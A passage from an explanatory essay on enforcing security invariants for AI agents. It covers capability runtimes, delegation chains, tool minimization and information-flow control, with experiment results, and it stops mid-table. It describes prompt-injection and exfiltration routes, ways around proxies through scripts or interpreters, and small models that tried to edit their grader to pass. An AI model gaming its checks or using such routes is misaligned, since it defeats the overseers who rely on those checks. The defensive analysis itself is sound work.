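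The other result concerns a system that McLean (1987) calls System Z in *Reasoning About Security Models*. It starts in a state that is secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition, and it has only one kind of action. When a program asks for access to any file, the system lowers every program and every file to the lowest security level, records the permission and opens the file. No program is then reading above its clearance, because every file is at the lowest level. An auditor who examined each state would find no violation, although every program can read every file.

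The accounts-payable version needs only one badly chosen permission. A forged invoice asks for payment to a new account, and the assistant adds the account to the register and pays it. At every moment it has paid only accounts in the register. The controller therefore has to fix a rule about transitions as well as a rule about states:

$$C' \subseteq C \quad\text{unless the controller authorises the change.}$$

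Narrowing, which only removes permissions, can then happen at any time, while widening needs the controller. But when a supplier leaves the register, the harness must also delete the grant to pay that supplier, or $G \subseteq C$ stops being true. The Basic Security Theorem has the same requirement in its clause about withdrawing old accesses.

Some defenders of the Bell-LaPadula model replied that it assumes the tranquility principle, under which security levels don't change while programs are using the files. McLean answered that the published model doesn't contain this principle and that one of its example rules breaks it. He added that a model allowing no exceptions would be "too confining to be practical". The usual response is to distinguish strong and weak versions of the principle. Under strong tranquility, levels never change during normal operation, which for the assistant would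 mean no new suppliers while it is running. Under weak tranquility, levels may change only in ways that don't violate the policy.

Most companies would want weak tranquility, but it does not specify who may change the levels. McLean's own repair let an action change either the accesses or the levels, but not both at once, and only if no existing access ended up in violation. He then criticised it as too lax, since anyone could raise a program's clearance while it had no files open, and noted that neither his version nor the original gave this power to a security officer. For an agent, the identity of the person who may raise the ceiling should also be held fixed.

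### Three candidates

Here is how the four tests apply to three things a company might want to promise about the assistant:

| Test | "Never pays an account outside the supplier register" | "Follows its system prompt" | "Acts in the user's interest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns effects outside the model | Yes | For some clauses, such as a ban on outside email | Partly; it also depends on what the user wants |
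| Nothing the agent can write decides it | Yes, if the agent can't edit the register | Yes, if the agent can't edit the prompt | No, where the main evidence is the agent's own account |
| Every relevant action passes the check | Yes, if all payments go through one gateway | No; much of the prompt governs wording and judgement | No; an agent can also do harm by failing to act |
| A violation shows at a definite moment | Yes, at the payment request | For some clauses | Rarely |

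The promise about the register passes, but it is narrow. The assistant could keep it while paying a supplier twice, paying a forged invoice for work that a genuine supplier never did, or paying nobody. Schneider notes that stopping more runs never breaks a safety property, so a policy that forbids everything satisfies them all. A promise of this kind limits the damage, but the company must find out by other means whether the agent does its job well.

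"Follows its system prompt" has a defect that the table doesn't show, which is that its requirements change when the developer edits the prompt, even though its wording doesn't. If the developer accidentally deletes the payment limit, the assistant can pay any amount and still follow its prompt perfectly. It is better to move the useful clauses out of the prompt. For example, a program can enforce a ban on emailing outsiders by checking the address in the tool call.

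It is hard to check whether an agent serves the user's interest, because that requires comparing what the agent did with what it could have done, and a monitor records only what it did. User ratings are an unreliable substitute, since the agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds was earning high ones. The user's interest is no less important than the supplier register, but a company has to pursue it through training, testing and human judgement, and can't promise in advance that every future configuration will serve it.

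### Can a trained model hold an invariant?

Writers on agent security disagree about whether such aims should be called "invariants". In *AI Invariants Part 1*, published by the security firm Securosis, Chris and Rich (2026) say that an invariant must hold without exception. They don't accept the model as a control point because it may answer the same question differently each time. They also reject classifiers, the smaller models that scan prompts and answers for abuse, and would instead put the invariants in the harness, which is ordinary software. The model's unpredictability is no obstacle in their view, since organisations already hold unpredictable employees to fixed limits.

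Farris and Septon (2026) apply a looser standard in an earlier post on the same site, *AI Security Invariants*. They include "model enforced invariants" that are set in prompts and guardrails, such as never disparaging competitors and never revealing credentials. They concede that whether these "will always hold true" is a matter of probability. Two of their lists include the rule that a company's AI should not injure anyone or allow harm through inaction. A company can only hope that the model follows this rule, but it can enforce the application version, which is never to connect the AI to systems on which lives depend. That version covers less, because an AI without such access can still allow harm by doing nothing.

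Chris and Rich reach a sound conclusion, but Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the whole mechanism supports it better than randomness does. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would be no easier to trust on prompts that nobody has tried. GCOS III was ordinary software, and testers still broke into it repeatedly. Anderson's requirement explains both cases because it rules out both a language model and a large, tangled harness. The invariants therefore need a small part of the harness that someone can check completely.

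Anderson thought that even a good test record could not make up for this. The Air Force had used teams of specialists to try to break into its computers, and he argued that if a team failed to break in, the system's security would still be unknown. Chen's models had a perfect record before any summary, but nobody could have predicted from it how they would behave after one.

There is still a case for giving trained behaviour some role in oversight, because many of the things people want from an agent fail the four tests but still need to be overseen. Training can also make behaviour fairly steady. In Chen's experiment, summaries weakened trained norms far less than they weakened company rules. A company can measure such a tendency and set a minimum rate for it, as probabilistic contracts do. But calling it an invariant encourages people to rely on it in the cases where it fails.

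Haryanto proposes using both kinds of check. A person or institution writes a mandate that the agent can't create, edit or revoke. A deterministic program tests each proposed action against the mandate's formal constraints, then allows it, denies it or escalates it to a named person. If the program allows the action, a second language model looks for subtler problems, such as an action that satisfies the constraints but defeats their purpose. This model can change "allow" to "escalate" or "deny", but never the reverse.

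Schneider's results show why this ordering works. Stopping more runs can't break a safety property, so adding an unreliable check can't weaken a reliable one. If an attacker fools the second model, the formal constraints still apply. An overly strict second model delays work and leaves the named person with more questions to answer.

The four tests also separate the stronger parts of Haryanto's invariants from the weaker ones. One invariant requires both checks to allow an action before it goes ahead. The harness can guarantee that the second model gave its approval, but not that the approval was correct. Another requires an escalated action to stop and its justification to reach the named person. A monitor can enforce the stop, but delivery is an "eventually" requirement and may fail. A third forbids acting on evidence that has changed since the check, so the check and the action must use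 the same snapshot of the records. Haryanto lists this timing problem among the questions to settle before anyone builds the system.

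## Can an agent's authority stay fixed while its abilities grow?

The controller's limit survived the new bank-transfer tool because the harness checked a separate list of grants. Agent libOS, Zhang's runtime, applies the same idea to an agent that can load skills, write its own tools, start sub-agents and save copies of itself. All of these can enlarge what the agent can ask for, but none of them should enlarge what it may affect. Write $A_p$ for the action surface of agent $p$, $C_p^{\text{ext}}$ for its authority over resources that already exist or lie outside the runtime, and $M_p$ for its ceiling. If $\Delta^+$ means that something has grown, the claim is

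$$\Delta^{+}A_p \not\Rightarrow \Delta^{+}C_p^{\text{ext}} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta^{+}A_p \not\Rightarrow \Delta^{+}M_p.$$

The struck-through arrows mean that growth on the left does not by itself produce growth on the right. Authority can still grow, but only when somebody grants more. If the developer installs a payment skill on Monday and the controller adds a supplier on Tuesday, the assistant is allowed to pay the new supplier because the controller added it.

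### Six conditions for one action

The runtime has three parts, which Zhang calls planes. One decides whether an operation may go ahead, another applies separate limits on where data may go, and the third keeps the record. For agent $p$ to carry out a request $r$, the first plane requires

$$\text{live}(p) \land \text{cap}(C_p,r) \land \text{ceiling}(M_p,r) \land \text{policyOrHuman}(p,r) \land \text{budget}(p,r) \land \text{primitive}(r).$$

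Suppose the accounts-payable assistant asks to prepare a payment to account 17. The assistant must be a running agent that the runtime recognises. It also needs a capability in the computer-security sense, which is an unforgeable grant that names a resource and the operations its holder may perform on it. The payment must fall under the ceiling for the task, and either a fixed rule or a person must approve it. The request must also fit the agent's budget, which limits things like tool calls and computing time, and pass through a primitive, the routine that actually touches the resource. The primitive identifies the account and checks the assistant's authority over it, so the same check applies whether the request came from an approved tool, a new skill or code that the assistant wrote a minute ago.

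Since all six conditions must hold, none can make up for another. A payment the controller has approved still can't go ahead if the agent lacks the capability, and a broad capability doesn't let the agent exceed a narrow ceiling. Once a person has approved a request, the runtime checks the agent, the resource, the arguments and the ceiling again before acting. This second check deals with much of the timing problem Haryanto left open, where the facts change between the check and the action.

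The ceiling only works if the deployer writes one. Otherwise, the runtime creates a default record, which restricts the permissions the agent can later request for itself but not those the deployer later grants. Within a ceiling, leaving out the list of permitted outside effects adds no restriction, whereas an empty list forbids all of them. A controller who has approved "Agent libOS with a ceiling" should therefore check that the file contains one.

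### What each kind of self-modification can widen

Zhang goes through the ways in which an agent can change itself and states for each whether it adds authority over existing resources. The main ones are:

| Change | What it can widen | Authority over existing resources |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a skill | Instructions and the tools the model can see | None; each tool still needs its own grants |
| Writing a tool | The code the agent can run | None; the code reaches the runtime only through checked calls |
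| Starting from a new image, a package of prompt, tools and settings | Almost the whole configuration | None; an approved package may bring access to files in a fresh private folder |
| Restoring or copying a saved state | Earlier memory, tools and skills | None; a permission revoked since then stays revoked |
| Starting a sub-agent | A new agent with its own memory and action surface | None; the sub-agent receives equal or smaller authority |
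| Saving to memory | The notes available to later prompts | None, apart from access to the new note itself |
| Connecting an outside server | The tools the agent can ask for | None; each tool needs its own authority |

The exceptions concern resources that didn't exist before the change. An agent has to be able to read a note it saves, so the runtime gives it access. This seems harmless as long as the new resource can't take the place of an old one, as a new note would if another program treated its contents as the supplier register.

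The table is the first of four invariants. The second requires every call to an outside system to meet all the conditions at the moment the runtime sends it. Under the third, the runtime records what it is about to do before doing it and links the final outcome to that record. The fourth forbids the runtime from repeating a call merely because it has restarted after a crash. (There is one documented exception to the second and third, a read-only look at a local code repository before authorisation.)

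The invariants about records and restarts also protect authority. Suppose the controller gives the assistant permission for one payment, and the runtime crashes after sending the request but before the bank replies. The bank may or may not have acted. If the runtime restored the permission and tried again, a grant for one payment could produce two. Agent libOS marks the outcome as unknown, treats the permission as used and waits for better evidence. It restores the permission only if it can establish that the call never began.

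These guarantees depend on a large trusted base: the runtime, a conventional Python process, the database, the operating system and the software that connects to each outside service. This base is much larger than the small mechanism that Anderson thought people could analyse completely. Zhang also offers no proof that the code satisfies the invariants.

Git, a program for managing versions of code, is an example of why such a runtime grows. It accepts so many options and settings that an agent free to write its own Git commands could indirectly choose which program runs or where data goes. Zhang therefore replaced free-form commands with a fixed set of typed operations and left out those that change where code is sent. But if a deployer also authorises a general-purpose interpreter, the agent can get round this restriction by using the interpreter to run Git with the full rights of the user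 account.

### What the tests of Agent libOS show

Zhang wrote 33 test tasks in which a fixed script, and not a model, makes the requests. Each task lists allowed and forbidden effects, and many of them try to gain authority through self-modification. Zhang ran the same tasks on the full runtime, on versions with one part removed, and on three simpler designs:

| Version | Safe tasks, of 33 | Unauthorised effects | False denials |
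|---|---|---|---|
| Full Agent libOS | 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| No approval check at the primitive | 33 | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
| No separation between agents' memory areas | 31 | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| No reduction of authority when an agent is copied | 32 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |
| Tools called directly | 13 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Confirmation requested before tool calls | 13 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
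| Whole categories of tool allowed or blocked | 13 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |

All three simple designs, including the one that asks for confirmation, let through 20 unauthorised effects. Blocking by category also refused most of the effects it should have allowed. Zhang built these designs without the parts under test, so the results show what happens in this suite when those parts are missing, but not how commercial products would perform.

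Tests with one part removed give weaker evidence for the individual parts. Removing the approval check let through no unauthorised effects, so the suite has no case where that check alone prevented a forbidden act. The evidence for reducing authority when an agent copies itself comes from a single task.

A test suite written by the system's own author can show that the software refuses what the author meant it to refuse. That is useful because a sound design can have faulty code. The suite can't show how often an agent would find a route the author overlooked, since the same person chose both the routes and the defences. More tests by the same author would help only a little. An outside team might find other routes, but if it found none, Anderson's objection would still apply.

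Zhang also ran a real model 42 times, always in the same configuration. Twelve runs covered four kinds of job. In one kind, the agent handled a case in a customer portal that contained a planted instruction, and had to issue exactly one partial refund despite a runtime restart partway through. All 12 runs were safe and completed their tasks. With so few runs, even if the true failure rate were 22%, about one set of 12 in twenty would have no failures. The other 30 runs compared short and long tool lists.

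### A commitment that anyone can check

Zhang bases the argument for the invariants on the runtime's design. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Governed Individuation* for an agent that keeps learning after deployment. At start-up, their system binds the agent to a frozen commitment $S$, which contains the agent's mandate, forbidden actions and ceiling $\ell_S$. A hash function turns $S$ into a short digest $H = h(S)$, and nobody can feasibly find a different commitment with the same digest. The system recomputes $H$ at every start. Memory, skills, tool versions and the model's weights are outside $S$, so they can change without changing $H$.

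A matching digest shows the controller that the commitment is the one somebody approved. It doesn't show whether the ceiling is sensible, whether the software enforces it, or which model is running. Qin and colleagues tested whether a model's answers to 24 multiple-choice questions about rules could reveal that it had been swapped. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same correct answer to every question, so the test would not have detected a swap between them.

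The gate in this system judges actions by their effects and ignores their names. Examples of effects are reading a secret, sending to the network and changing a policy. The effects form a lattice, which is a collection of levels with an order and a way of combining them. In the version that Qin and colleagues built, an action either has a given kind of effect or lacks it, so comparing levels amounts to comparing sets. $x \sqsubseteq y$ means that $y$ contains every effect in $x$, and $x \sqcup y$ is the two together. Before an action $\pi$ runs in a context $\sigma$, a verifier estimates its effects, $A(\pi,\sigma)$, and the gate allows the action exactly when

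$$A(\pi,\sigma) \sqsubseteq \ell_S.$$

The verifier is sound if it never omits an effect that the action turns out to have. It may still include effects that don't occur, and then the gate refuses some harmless actions.

Theorem 1 assumes that nothing the agent learns can write to the commitment, the store of signatures, the verifier or the gate. Let $V_n$ be the event that, somewhere in a run of $n$ checks, an action's true effects exceed the ceiling. Then

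$$\Pr[V_n] \le \delta_A(n) + \delta_{\text{impl}} + \delta_{\text{hash}}.$$

The three terms are the probabilities that the verifier misses an effect, that something bypasses the gate, and that someone substitutes another commitment with the same digest. The proof is that the gate allows only actions whose estimated effects are within the ceiling, so an action's true effects can exceed the ceiling only if one of these three failures occurs.

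The bound does not depend on what the agent has learned. An agent that draws a completely wrong conclusion about its own rules gains no authority, though it may become too cautious or waste time on requests that the gate refuses.

This is correct, but $\delta_A(n)$ is a probability for the whole run, so it may grow with the length of the run. A verifier with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of error on each check would have a 63% chance of at least one error over 10,000 checks. Learning may also raise the error rate, because an agent that changes what it proposes may propose more of what the verifier gets wrong. For the theorem to cover every way of learning, $\delta_A(n)$ has to bound the probability of error for the worst possible sequence of proposals. An error rate measured on a set of test cases doesn't provide such a bound.

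Theorem 3 concerns changes to the commitment itself. The system accepts a change without the operator's signature only if the change purely narrows what the agent may do. Replacing one permission with another counts as widening, so swapping permission to send email for permission to issue refunds would require a signature. The signature also covers the current digest, so nobody can reuse the signature on a different commitment. The probability that the agent widens its own ceiling is then no greater than the combined probability of a forged signature, two commitments with the same digest, or a software fault. The theorem does not cover cases where the operator is tricked into signing, or address who should have the power to sign.

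### Two permitted skills, one forbidden combination

Theorem 2 allows the agent to write any number of new skills and combine them. But two skills that are harmless separately can do harm when combined. Suppose the assistant has one skill that reads suppliers' secret bank details and another that sends a request to a web service for exchange rates. The ceiling allows both reading the secret, $r$, and sending to the network, $n$. A skill that ran the first and then the second could send the bank details to the web service.

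Adding up the effects of the two parts doesn't catch this. Since $r \sqsubseteq \ell_S$ and $n \sqsubseteq \ell_S$, it follows that $r \sqcup n \sqsubseteq \ell_S$, whatever the two skills are. Qin and colleagues therefore add a separate effect $f$ for the flow of secret data to the network. Neither skill has this effect alone, and the ceiling doesn't allow it. If $\pi_1$ reads the secret and $\pi_2$ sends the request, the verifier must report at least

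$$A(\pi_1;\pi_2,\sigma) \sqsupseteq r \sqcup n \sqcup f \not\sqsubseteq \ell_S,$$

so the gate refuses the combination. A gate that checked only the names of the two skills would find both on its approved list.

The theorem assumes that every basic skill has a sound verifier, that all the ways skills can interact are listed, and that the verifier includes any interaction that might occur. Induction on program structure then shows that no program the gate admits can exceed the ceiling, however many skills the agent has written. This guarantee depends heavily on the assumptions. If nobody had included $f$, the theorem would still hold for the remaining effects, but the bank details would leave the company.

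The theorem also applies to skills that the agent submits as a single program. An agent working in a loop would more naturally read the bank details in one call and contact the web service in the next. The gate can catch this only if the context $\sigma$ records that the agent has already read the secret, so the controller has to check whether the gate keeps a record of earlier calls. The experiments on the gate don't show whether it does, because their ceiling forbids reading secrets at all.

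### What the gate stopped

Qin and colleagues asked two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, to fix bugs and kept telling them that their code was still failing. The models sometimes proposed to edit the file that graded their work, which was forbidden. Across all tasks, the rate of forbidden proposals was 27% for Mistral and 31% for Qwen. Each model made such a proposal in all 12 runs of its hardest task, but rarely or never on tasks it could solve honestly. The gate blocked all of these edits, which the software carried out when the gate was absent.

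As Qin and colleagues point out, the zero follows from how the gate works, so only a fault in the code could have produced a different number. The results for genuine fixes are more informative. On one task, Qwen found the genuine fix in 12 of 12 runs with the gate and 9 of 12 without it. On the hardest tasks, neither model found it with or without the gate, so preventing the shortcut didn't make the models better at programming.

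How useful the guarantee is depends on the verifier. Qin and colleagues tested four versions against 32 attempts to produce a forbidden effect. A version that judged an action by its name and stated purpose wrongly allowed 75% of them. Matching fragments of text reduced this to 50%, and working out beforehand which file the action would touch reduced it to 25%. The last version also tracked which files the action opened while it ran, and allowed none.

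That order is convincing, since each version had more information about what the action really did. The final zero is less convincing because the researchers designed both the attempts and the monitors. Every monitor also scored the same on all four kinds of forbidden effect, so the 32 attempts amount to about eight different tests. In addition, the working monitor covers only files opened within a single process.

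Qin and colleagues note that verifying arbitrary commands and scripts is undecidable in general, and they don't claim to have a sound verifier for them. A deployer can avoid part of this problem by giving the agent fewer kinds of action, as Zhang did with Git. An accounts-payable assistant, for example, has little need to write scripts, and the effects of a payment request with an account number and an amount are much easier to verify than those of a script.

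A contained agent can still waste time by repeatedly asking for things it can't have, so Qin and colleagues also studied whether agents learn from refusals. They had three small models write a general rule based on past refusals, then gave them new decisions to make. The rate of forbidden proposals fell from 34% to zero for Mistral, from 43% to 26% for Qwen and from 55% to 43% for Phi-3.5-mini. But records that paired the refusals with the wrong reasons worked as well or better, so the models had probably become more cautious in general rather than learned the rule. With seven new tasks per model, none of the improvements was statistically significant.

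The rates for these small models can't be used to predict what current models would do. On a separate set of written decisions, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose no forbidden action even without guidance. But a good record on written decisions doesn't justify leaving excess authority in place. According to the UK AI Security Institute, agents tested in July 2026 took unsanctioned actions because they could do more than they were meant to do.

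### Passing work to sub-agents

When the assistant hands supplier look-ups to a sub-agent, the harness has to determine whose authority applies. Many systems check only the authority of the most recent caller. If the sub-agent runs under a company account that can edit the supplier register, the assistant, which is only allowed to read the register, can get it changed by asking the sub-agent. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority acts on behalf of a caller with less.

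Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, treats the whole chain of delegation as the actor. The first link is the person or service that started the task, and link $i$ holds a set of capabilities $K_i$. Each delegation must satisfy

$$K_{i+1} \subseteq K_i,$$

which is attenuation: an agent can pass on the authority it holds or less, but never more. The authority for an action is whatever every link in the chain holds,

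$$K^{*} = \bigcap_{i=0}^{n} K_i.$$

Suppose the controller can read the register, edit it and prepare payments. The controller gives the assistant permission to read and to prepare payments, and the assistant gives the sub-agent permission to read. The intersection contains only reading. If the assistant tried to give the sub-agent permission to edit, the system would reject the delegation as malformed, because the assistant does not have that permission. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's question of whether a right can leak is easy to answer for a chain like this, because no agent can obtain a right that the person at the start did not have.

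Every capability also has an expiry time, which delegation can make earlier but not later. The delegating party signs each link in the delegation chain. An attacker who takes over the sub-agent can therefore do only what the sub-agent was allowed to do, and only until its permissions expire.

Tallam describes each step of attenuation as strictly reducing authority, but the definition permits equality, so the assistant could give the sub-agent all the authority it holds. The rule stops the sub-agent from having more authority than its parent, but someone still has to limit that authority to what the sub-agent needs.

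Revocation is also difficult because Tallam's chain records the capabilities that each party held at the time of delegation. If the controller withdraws the assistant's payment permission at noon, a sub-agent that received it at 11:50 for an hour still has it in its recorded set until 12:50. Short expiry times limit the damage. Zhang's stricter approach compares a saved agent's permissions with the current ones when the agent is restored or copied, and removes any that were revoked in the meantime.

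Attenuation applies to one chain at a time, so it doesn't prevent two sub-agents from combining what they have. One might read the bank details and pass them to another that is allowed to contact the web. Each has less authority than the assistant, but together they have the same combination of permissions as in the previous example. To address this, Tallam adds rules about the session, such as forbidding an agent to send anything outside after it has read confidential material.

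The five planes of the title are a reasoning plane, which makes one decision about each proposed action, and the company's existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data, which enforce that decision. The reasoning plane bases the decision on the chain of delegation, the history of the session and the agent's own plan. Because the agent writes the plan, any limit that depends on it has a weakness. The controller can still rely on the intersection $K^{*}$ if the plan is misleading, because $K^{*}$ doesn't depend on the plan.

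Tallam argues for these properties from the design's structure but doesn't formally prove them. A test implementation of the decision engine preserved attenuation in every trial and took a few microseconds per decision. The design has not yet been tested on a benchmark with live agents.

### Is a visible tool already a form of authority?

In Zhang's runtime, seeing a tool gives the agent no authority. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, take the opposite position and treat every visible tool as temporary authority. An agent summarising an email doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting mail, so they would keep those tools out of its list. If the tools were in the list while the agent read an attacker's email, safety would depend on the model refusing to use them.

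Their method labels each tool as low, medium or high risk and looks for the best sequence of tools $\pi$ to reach the goal. Each tool $t_i$ has a cost $c_i$, normally one step, and a risk penalty:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{t_i \in \pi} c_i + \lambda \sum_{t_i \in \pi} \text{risk}(t_i).$$

The risk is 0, 1 or 4, and a lower score is better. With the default $\lambda = 2$, the method prefers a safe route to one with a single high-risk action, even if the safe route takes several more steps. A medium- or high-risk tool appears in the list only when it is the next step on the chosen route and the system has established the facts that authorise it, for example that the user has confirmed the recipient.

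Iyer and Babu first tested this with a simulated agent that obeys every planted instruction if it can see the necessary tool. When the agent could see the whole registry of about 100 tools, every attack succeeded. When it could see only the tools needed for the next step, chosen without regard to risk, 25% of attacks succeeded. With their method, none succeeded, and the agent still completed all its tasks. They repeated the last two conditions with seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, and the attack success rate fell from 25% to zero for every model.

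These uniform results reflect the benchmark more than the models. In 20 of the 80 tasks, the ordinary filter revealed a dangerous tool too early, and the researchers required the model to pick a tool where the interface allowed it. The zero also follows from the tool's absence from the visible list, assuming the software refuses calls to unlisted tools.

That assumption explains most of the disagreement with Zhang. In a harness that runs any tool the model can see, the tool list is the agent's authority. In Agent libOS, a call to a visible tool can fail the check at the resource, and trusted software can call a tool that the model can't see. Each description is accurate for the harness it assumes. A company whose harness checks only the list should follow Iyer and Babu's advice until it has a better check.

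Hiding tools is also useful alongside a check on authority. The assistant may have permission to email suppliers when its current task is only to read invoices. An attacker could then persuade it to send a harmful message that its permission covers. Agent libOS would allow the message if it met every condition. Iyer and Babu's method would prevent it by leaving the email tool out of the list.

But hiding tools can't replace the check, because once the email tool appears, the method doesn't examine whether the assistant has filled in the right address. Iyer and Babu say it doesn't prevent such bad arguments. The facts that authorise a tool also need protection, since the defence fails if an attacker can forge them. Choosing these facts well is a separate problem. In the benchmark, reading an email is enough to establish approval to delete it, which is a much weaker condition than most users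 would expect from "approval".

In the remaining 30 runs of Agent libOS, Zhang compared an agent that was shown tools as it loaded skills with one that was shown nearly all of them from the start. Each agent completed the observable task in all 15 of its runs, and 13 of those runs also met every other criterion, such as ending properly. The shorter tool list cut the average number of prompt tokens by about a third but raised the number of model calls from 3.7 to 6.6 per task. The runs tested how well the agents chose the right tools under identical authority, so they can't show whether the shorter list made attacks less likely to succeed.

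## Can limits on where information goes survive changing memory and tools?

Permitted actions can do harm in combination, as with the skill that read suppliers' bank details and the one that contacted a web service. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. The email contains salary data that the company wanted to keep internal. Such gaps seem to be common. The paper cites a testing tool that found 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools, in 19 of 20 agent applications.

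*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of an agent that needs a secret key to deploy software. Withdrawing one of the agent's permissions would keep the key from leaking, but the agent could no longer deploy the software. The limit therefore has to apply to where the key goes after the agent reads it.

### Labels and the rules for combining them

Information-flow control is a method from the 1970s for setting such limits. The harness attaches a label to each piece of data, works out a label for anything derived from it, and checks the label before the data reaches a sink, which is any place data can be sent. In the version that Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, use for agents, a label has two parts: confidentiality $c$, for how sensitive the data is, and integrity $i$, for how far it can be trusted. If the levels form a simple ranking, data derived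 from two sources gets the label

$$(c_1,i_1)\sqcup(c_2,i_2)=\big(\max(c_1,c_2),\ \min(i_1,i_2)\big).$$

The result is as sensitive as the more sensitive source and only as trustworthy as the less trusted one. A tool $f$ may receive data labelled $(c,i)$ only if

$$c \le C_f \quad\text{and}\quad i \ge I_f,$$

where $C_f$ is the highest sensitivity the tool may receive and $I_f$ is the lowest trust it accepts. The condition on $c$ is Bell and LaPadula's rule against copying secrets into less protected places. The condition on $i$ keeps unreliable data out of important actions.

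Suppose the accounts-payable assistant combines a supplier's register entry, which is confidential and trusted, with an outside email, which is neither. The result is confidential and untrusted. The harness blocks the result from being sent to an unapproved web address because it is confidential, and from being used as the account number for a payment because it is untrusted. Agent libOS applies this kind of check to every outgoing call. The agent's replies need a check too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) treats each reply channel as a sink, so that a public chat can't receive everything that a company's internal chat can.

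These rules don't refer to any particular prompt, note or tool, so they are good candidates for an invariant. But they are harder to apply to a language model than to an ordinary program, where a compiler can trace which variables went into a result. Nobody can reliably trace what went into a language model's output, so, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out, the harness has to treat whatever the model writes as depending on everything it has read.

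### A budget for every value

ChainCaps doesn't use levels of sensitivity. Instead, it gives every value a budget, which is the set of sinks the value may still reach. It is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its MCP servers and sees each tool call and result. When a value arrives from a source $o$, the proxy gives it that source's initial budget, $\text{Init}(o)$. When a tool $t$ turns inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$ into an output $y$, the output's budget is

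$$B(y)=\text{Pass}(t)\cap B(x_1)\cap\dots\cap B(x_k),$$

where $\text{Pass}(t)$ is the most that any output of that tool may be used for. Before a call that has an outside effect, the proxy works out which values contributed to the arguments. It allows the call only if the budget of every one of them includes the sink.

Jiang and colleagues work through a summary that merges salary data with public news. The agent may show the salary data to the user and do nothing else with it. It may show the news or send it over the web. If the summarising tool adds no restriction of its own, then

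$$B(\text{summary})=\{\text{show}\}\cap\{\text{show},\text{send}\}=\{\text{show}\}.$$

The user can read the summary, but the proxy blocks it from being sent. Translating the summary or rewriting it ten times makes no difference, because intersecting sets can't add members to them. The proxy also keeps a budget for the model's whole context, because it can't determine which parts of the prompt influenced an answer.

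From this, Jiang and colleagues prove that composition can't create new permissions. If the proxy allows a call without a special release, every source that contributed to the call was permitted from the start to reach that sink. The proof is by induction, like the ones for grants, so it holds for any sequence of tools.

However, the proof relies on a manifest for each tool, which is a file listing the tool's sources, its sinks and what its outputs may be used for. If the payment tool gains a field that sends a copy of each record to a web address, and nobody adds that sink to the manifest, the proxy will check the payment and miss the copy. For a tool without a manifest, the proxy looks for keywords in the tool's name and description and refuses unknown sinks. The keyword search found every sink in the tools Jiang and colleagues studied, but with many false alarms. The company that runs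 the server writes the name and description, so a dishonest company could avoid the keywords.

### What the ChainCaps experiments found

Jiang and colleagues ran five models on 56 adversarial and 26 harmless tasks, three times each. Without ChainCaps, between 25.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 67.8% (Claude Sonnet 4) of the attacks succeeded. With it, between 0% and 4.8% succeeded, and the models still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent wrote a script and ran it later, or passed data through a chain of shell commands. The proxy doesn't monitor what happens inside a script or a shell.

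Those results depend on good manifests. In a separate comparison, manifests written by experts blocked all the attacks, manifests written with a checklist blocked 90.9%, and naive ones blocked 27.3% while letting only half of the harmless work finish. The percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, so the set of attacks may have been small, but the gap between 27.3% and 100% is too large to dismiss. For most companies, the hard part would be describing their tools correctly. The proxy itself adds a median delay of only 0.13 milliseconds per call.

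The paper also compares ChainCaps with a stand-in for FIDES, an earlier system from Microsoft, on recorded runs. For GPT-5.1, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of the recorded attacks and the stand-in blocked 16.1%. This is weak evidence about FIDES itself, because the stand-in gives each value a single level on one scale. The real FIDES can label a document with the set of people allowed to read it, and it combines two such sets by intersection, as ChainCaps does with budgets.

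Jiang and colleagues' guarantee explicitly excludes hidden channels, information that passes through the model's internal state, compromised tool servers, mistakes in the manifests, and effects that bypass the proxy. Each run also began in a fresh session, so the experiments don't cover notes that an agent saved weeks earlier.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

If everything the model reads affects the label of everything it writes, one option is to let it read less. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside data. As Girrens and Wang describe it, a privileged model translates the user's request into a program. A second, quarantined model reads emails and other outside text but can't call tools or change the program. A planted instruction to "forward the last ten messages" therefore can't add a step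 to the program.

Untrusted data could still corrupt a value within a step. If the program finds an invoice and pays it, the account number on the invoice may belong to a thief, even though every step is the one the user wanted. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may receive it. It calls these records capabilities, but they are attached to data and don't grant authority to an agent. A policy for the payment tool can then require that the account number come from a trusted source. Girrens and Wang note that the guarantee depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. A fixed plan also suits only jobs whose steps don't depend on what the agent finds.

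*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the model plan as it goes. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or ask a quarantined model a question about it. It can also open the variable, but then its context takes on the variable's label and the harness may refuse later tool calls.

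Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat tools. Against a basic agent, 152 attacks succeeded. Against FIDES with its policies switched on, the researchers counted none after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged. They had also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields where the benchmark plants attacks, a list that a real deployer does not have. The result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right.

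The effect on ordinary work was more informative. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
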